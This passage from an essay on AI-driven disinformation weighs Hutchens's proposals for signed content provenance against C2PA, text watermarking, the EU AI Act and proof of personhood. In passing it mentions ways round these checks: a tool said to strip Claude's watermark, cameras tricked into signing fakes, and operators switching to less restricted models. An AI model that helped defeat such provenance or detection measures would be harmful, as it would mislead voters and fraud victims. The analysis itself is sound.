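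Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 was a purer test. Days before the vote, a deepfake in the style of a broadcast by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it at once and won with about 63% of the vote. Her lead was large enough to hide a small effect, so a close election might have gone differently. Voters could also easily find out the truth, because the candidate, the broadcaster and the electoral authorities could all contradict the video. Gabon's opposition had no comparable source that it trusted.

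By the American midterms of 2026, attention had partly shifted to the chatbots that voters use themselves. Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create election information. He was introducing an interview with Lawrence Norden, who had just co-written a Brennan Center brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. One month after the vote, it is too early to estimate carefully how AI affected the results. Hutchens worries less about people who knowingly use a chatbot, but a voter who asks one where to vote and gets a wrong answer may have no reason to check it until the polls have closed.

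## Proving where content comes from, and other remedies

Hutchens doesn't think people can protect themselves for long by looking for flaws in fakes. He told CyberArk in April 2024 that bad spelling was no longer a reliable sign of a scam email, and that image generators had gone from drawing contorted fingers to near-realism in about a year. Video wasn't as realistic yet, but he expected it to catch up. He would rather people ask what the sender of a message wants them to do, and whether they trust where it came from.

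### Purpose, origin and the habit of distrust

His main example is the $25 million fraud in Hong Kong. An employee of the engineering firm Arup at first suspected a scam because the original message mentioned a secret transaction, which was the right answer to Hutchens's question about purpose. A deepfaked video call with familiar faces and voices then seemed to confirm where the message came from, and the employee paid.

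Hutchens told the story to show that a whole conversation may now take place with machines. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so the case is better evidence that recordings can be convincing than that machines can hold a conversation. Either way, the employee needed a check that the fraudsters didn't control and that didn't depend on recognising a fake, such as ringing the finance director on a known number. Hutchens takes a similar approach to his own money. He assumes that his social security number has already leaked, and he recommends freezing one's credit so that a thief who has the number still can't open an account.

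This works less well in politics. A voter can't ring the candidate, and asking what the sender wants doesn't help much when honest and dishonest campaigners want the same thing.

Hutchens's natural Turing test happens whenever a stranger writes to you. He told Sean Martin that people should keep in mind that they might be talking to a machine, without assuming that they are. He also expects this habit to do harm. People already ignore calls from unknown numbers, and he thinks they will come to treat all strangers that way, retreat into their "bubbles" and miss chances to connect.

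He offers no evidence beyond the phone calls, but his prediction is plausible. It also counts against his advice, because people who learn that any account may be a bot have an easy excuse to ignore an opponent's argument.

### How signed content would work

Hutchens set out his main technical remedy at the end of the interview with Martin. In his view, Silicon Valley was labelling AI-made content so that a checker could identify which model had produced a picture and when. He objected that anyone can remove such labels, usually by deleting the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. Some systems hide a mark in the last digits of the numbers that encode each pixel's colour, but a forger can scramble those digits without visibly changing the picture. A checker then can't distinguish the fake from a photograph that never had a label, so a missing label doesn't show whether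 a picture is real.

Hutchens proposes that all content, including ordinary photographs, state its origin through a hierarchy like the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. A bank that sets up a website creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Only the private key can produce the bank's digital signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. A certificate authority confirms that the bank controls its web address, then signs a certificate that ties the address to the public key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and check the certificate automatically.

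Suppose a commuter had photographed the undamaged Pentagon on the morning of the false explosion picture. Hutchens gave only an outline, but with ordinary digital signatures the process would go like this:

1. The phone's maker puts a private key in the phone, and an authority signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the commuter takes the picture, the phone computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does.
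3. The phone signs the hash, together with the time, and attaches the signature and certificate to the file.
4. A reader's browser recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted authority.

If a newspaper crops the photograph, the hash changes and the phone's signature no longer matches. The editing software therefore has to record the crop and add its own signature, which is why Hutchens wants software makers as well as phone makers to take part.

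Hutchens was wrong to say that nobody could easily strip out the origin under this system, because a forger can delete a signature as easily as a label. Signatures differ from labels in what a reader can conclude when one is missing, which depends on how many genuine pictures are signed. Suppose one picture in ten is fake and no fake has a valid signature. If half of all genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture has about an 18% chance of being fake. If 99% are signed, the chance is about 92%.

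### Where signatures fail

Hutchens admits that this needs nearly everyone to take part, and that a phone is a bad place to keep a private key. A bank keeps its key on a server that visitors can't touch, but a phone's owner can try to extract the key and use it to sign fakes.

Protected chips now make it much harder to extract a camera's signing key, but a forger may not need the key. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras, the Z6 III, to sign a picture it hadn't taken. A forger could also display a fake on a good screen and photograph it, and the signature would be valid because the camera did take that picture.

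A valid signature doesn't make a caption true, a limit Hutchens didn't mention in the interview. A genuine photograph of a fire in one city can circulate as proof of an explosion in another. A signed time and place would expose some of these tricks, but not a misleading angle or a false explanation of what is happening. Websites have the same problem, since a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a misspelt version of a bank's address. In Gabon, a signature could have shown that the president's staff had recorded his speech, but his critics didn't trust his staff.

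Provenance would be even less effective against the automated personas that Hutchens spent years building. Text copied from one window to another carries no file history. A signature would at best show which account or device sent a message, so someone operating a fake persona, such as a widower from Ohio, could correctly sign every message.

### Content Credentials

Much of what Hutchens proposed already existed when he proposed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for signed provenance records called Content Credentials. A credential records the tools used to make and edit a file and carries a signature backed by a certificate. *C2PA FAQs*, by the news media standards body IPTC, distinguishes C2PA from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019 to promote the technology. Leica and Nikon began adding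 support for the standard to their cameras in 2022, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025).

In late 2023, Hutchens described content credentials as "essentially digital watermarking" for generated content. This was unfair, because they are signed records rather than watermarks and were meant for ordinary photographs too. But he was right about how some companies would use them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures with AI edits, which PetaPixel called backward. Google's Pixel 10, released later in 2025, is closer to what Hutchens wanted, because its camera app attaches credentials to every photograph.

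Hutchens's complaint that marks are trivial to remove is correct for metadata but too sweeping for newer watermarks, which are part of the content itself. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can remove its credential. Google DeepMind designed its SynthID image watermark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

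Text is harder to mark. When several words fit equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a sky, a language model normally picks among them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding words now determine Claude's choice, so someone with the key can test whether a passage fits the pattern. The mark survives copying and pasting but not a complete rewrite. It is also unreliable in short passages, which is a serious weakness against fake personas because they mostly write short replies. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reported in August 2026 that a developer had released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. OpenAI's efforts mainly concern images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

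Signed records also endanger anonymous speech. Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, quotes a scenario from WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. A documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs editing software, which by default adds it to the credentials of every file she exports. Months later she sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, which she thinks is anonymous, but its credentials include her name. WITNESS also warns that a government could make journalists register before their work can carry verified credentials. Even without names, the times, places and device identifiers in many photographs could reveal a photographer's movements.

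Hutchens's version would increase this last risk, because every phone would sign every picture. Engineers can reduce it by using a new key for each photograph, as the Pixel 10 does, so that nobody can link two pictures by their keys. But a government that wanted to identify photographers could forbid that design.

### Labels and the law in late 2026

C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. But few pictures carry C2PA records. By July 2026, IPTC's running survey, *C2PA content credentials*, had found them in 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%. If only 0.22% of the genuine pictures in the earlier example were signed, an unsigned picture would still have about a 10% chance of being fake, the same as before anyone checked for a signature.

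Platforms also often fail to show labels that do exist. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest performed best, labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

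IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that the companies write and read different kinds of record. Meta's image generator used an older metadata field that LinkedIn didn't check, while Instagram, which Meta owns, checked that field but not C2PA records. By removing the marks first, a propagandist would avoid labels more often than these testers did.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-made content in a form that software can read. People must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and publishers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The European Commission notes that the law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking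 rules. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The chatbot rule spares customers of law-abiding businesses the natural Turing test, but it won't protect people from fraudsters, who are breaking the law anyway. The marking rule takes the approach that Hutchens rejected, since it covers AI-made content but not ordinary photographs. California's transparency law comes closer to his idea. From 2028, it is due to make new cameras and phones record a picture's origin by default, though owners will be able to turn this off. *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues that the European rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with foreign interference and internal division.

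Provenance may be more useful to organisations that want to show that their own material is real. The British government announced a trial of this in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. This use avoids the problem Hutchens raises of getting everyone to take part. If Ireland's national broadcaster had signed everything it published, viewers would still have had to check for a signature, but its absence would have been strong evidence against the fake report of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal, even if nobody else in Ireland signed anything.

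### Training, treaties and trust in the companies

Hutchens also wants better awareness training. He told CyberArk that many organisations still run only basic phishing tests or have staff click through an exercise once a year for a certificate. He would teach staff that a machine can now keep up a whole conversation, including by phone. This is sensible, but he also thinks almost anybody could soon be fooled, which is a reason not to rely on training.

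Hutchens told Barcode that global partnerships would be "critical" for society as a whole, but that he had very little faith in them. He compared the United States and China to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. He predicted that China would probably invade Taiwan within a couple of years, partly to cut off America's supply of advanced chips. He hoped he was wrong, and China has not invaded so far.

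The dilemma reasonably explains why neither country will slow down its most powerful AI. It applies much less to labels, because a country can require them with little sacrifice and without weakening its models. China has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025, and Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the other places with rules approved or about to take effect. None of these countries needed a treaty. Governments that run influence operations will presumably exempt themselves, and a treaty might not prevent that.

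Hutchens would have liked regulation, but he thought governments were less likely to act than Silicon Valley was to restrain itself, so he put his faith mostly in the people closest to the systems. He admitted that he couldn't tell how much of the companies' safety work was a facade.

The law has done more for labelling than companies' voluntary restraint. Technology companies had been promising to label AI content for two years when Indicator found that most of the labels were missing. Anthropic says it is watermarking text to comply with the EU law, and it is doing so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. A European rule has therefore changed what users elsewhere receive, without the global agreement Hutchens thought necessary.

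Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who examined the Gabon video, also no longer believes that detection alone is enough. In an interview with Scientific American, he argued for new liability rules and for action against the choke points that make digital deception cheap and profitable. This approach is better suited to fighting fraud than political propaganda, because a government that funds propaganda doesn't need to profit from it.

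### Other ways to stop an influence operation

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published a broader list of remedies in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* in January 2023, almost a year before Hutchens's book came out. They list possible measures against each thing a propagandist needs: a suitable model, access to it, a way to spread its output and an audience that it affects. They don't endorse or rank the measures, but suggest judging each by its technical and social feasibility, possible harms and likely effect. By those standards, Hutchens's proposal is technically promising but would require enormous cooperation, threaten privacy and achieve little until most people had adopted it.

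Developers could make models more factual, but an influence operation can spread true stories under false names. Developers could also restrict who uses their models. OpenAI and Anthropic close accounts they catch running influence operations, but the operators of the American bot network that Clemson University exposed in 2024 had switched from ChatGPT to a less restricted model. Such restrictions can make influence operations harder to run, but developers can't recall models that anyone can already download.

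Proof of personhood is the measure on the list that best fits Hutchens's personas. It requires users to show that they are human before they post. A platform might ask for a live video or a biometric scan, or set occasional tests. These checks address whether a person is behind the account, which provenance leaves open. A government could still hire people to pass the test and then let software write the posts, and a successful check could make a false persona more believable.

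The most ambitious attempt so far is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It launched in 2023 and scans people's irises to give each person a single digital identity. Kenya suspended its scanning within weeks, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024, both over concerns about personal data. Even a perfect scan would show only that a real person had obtained the identity, which they could then rent to someone with a bot.
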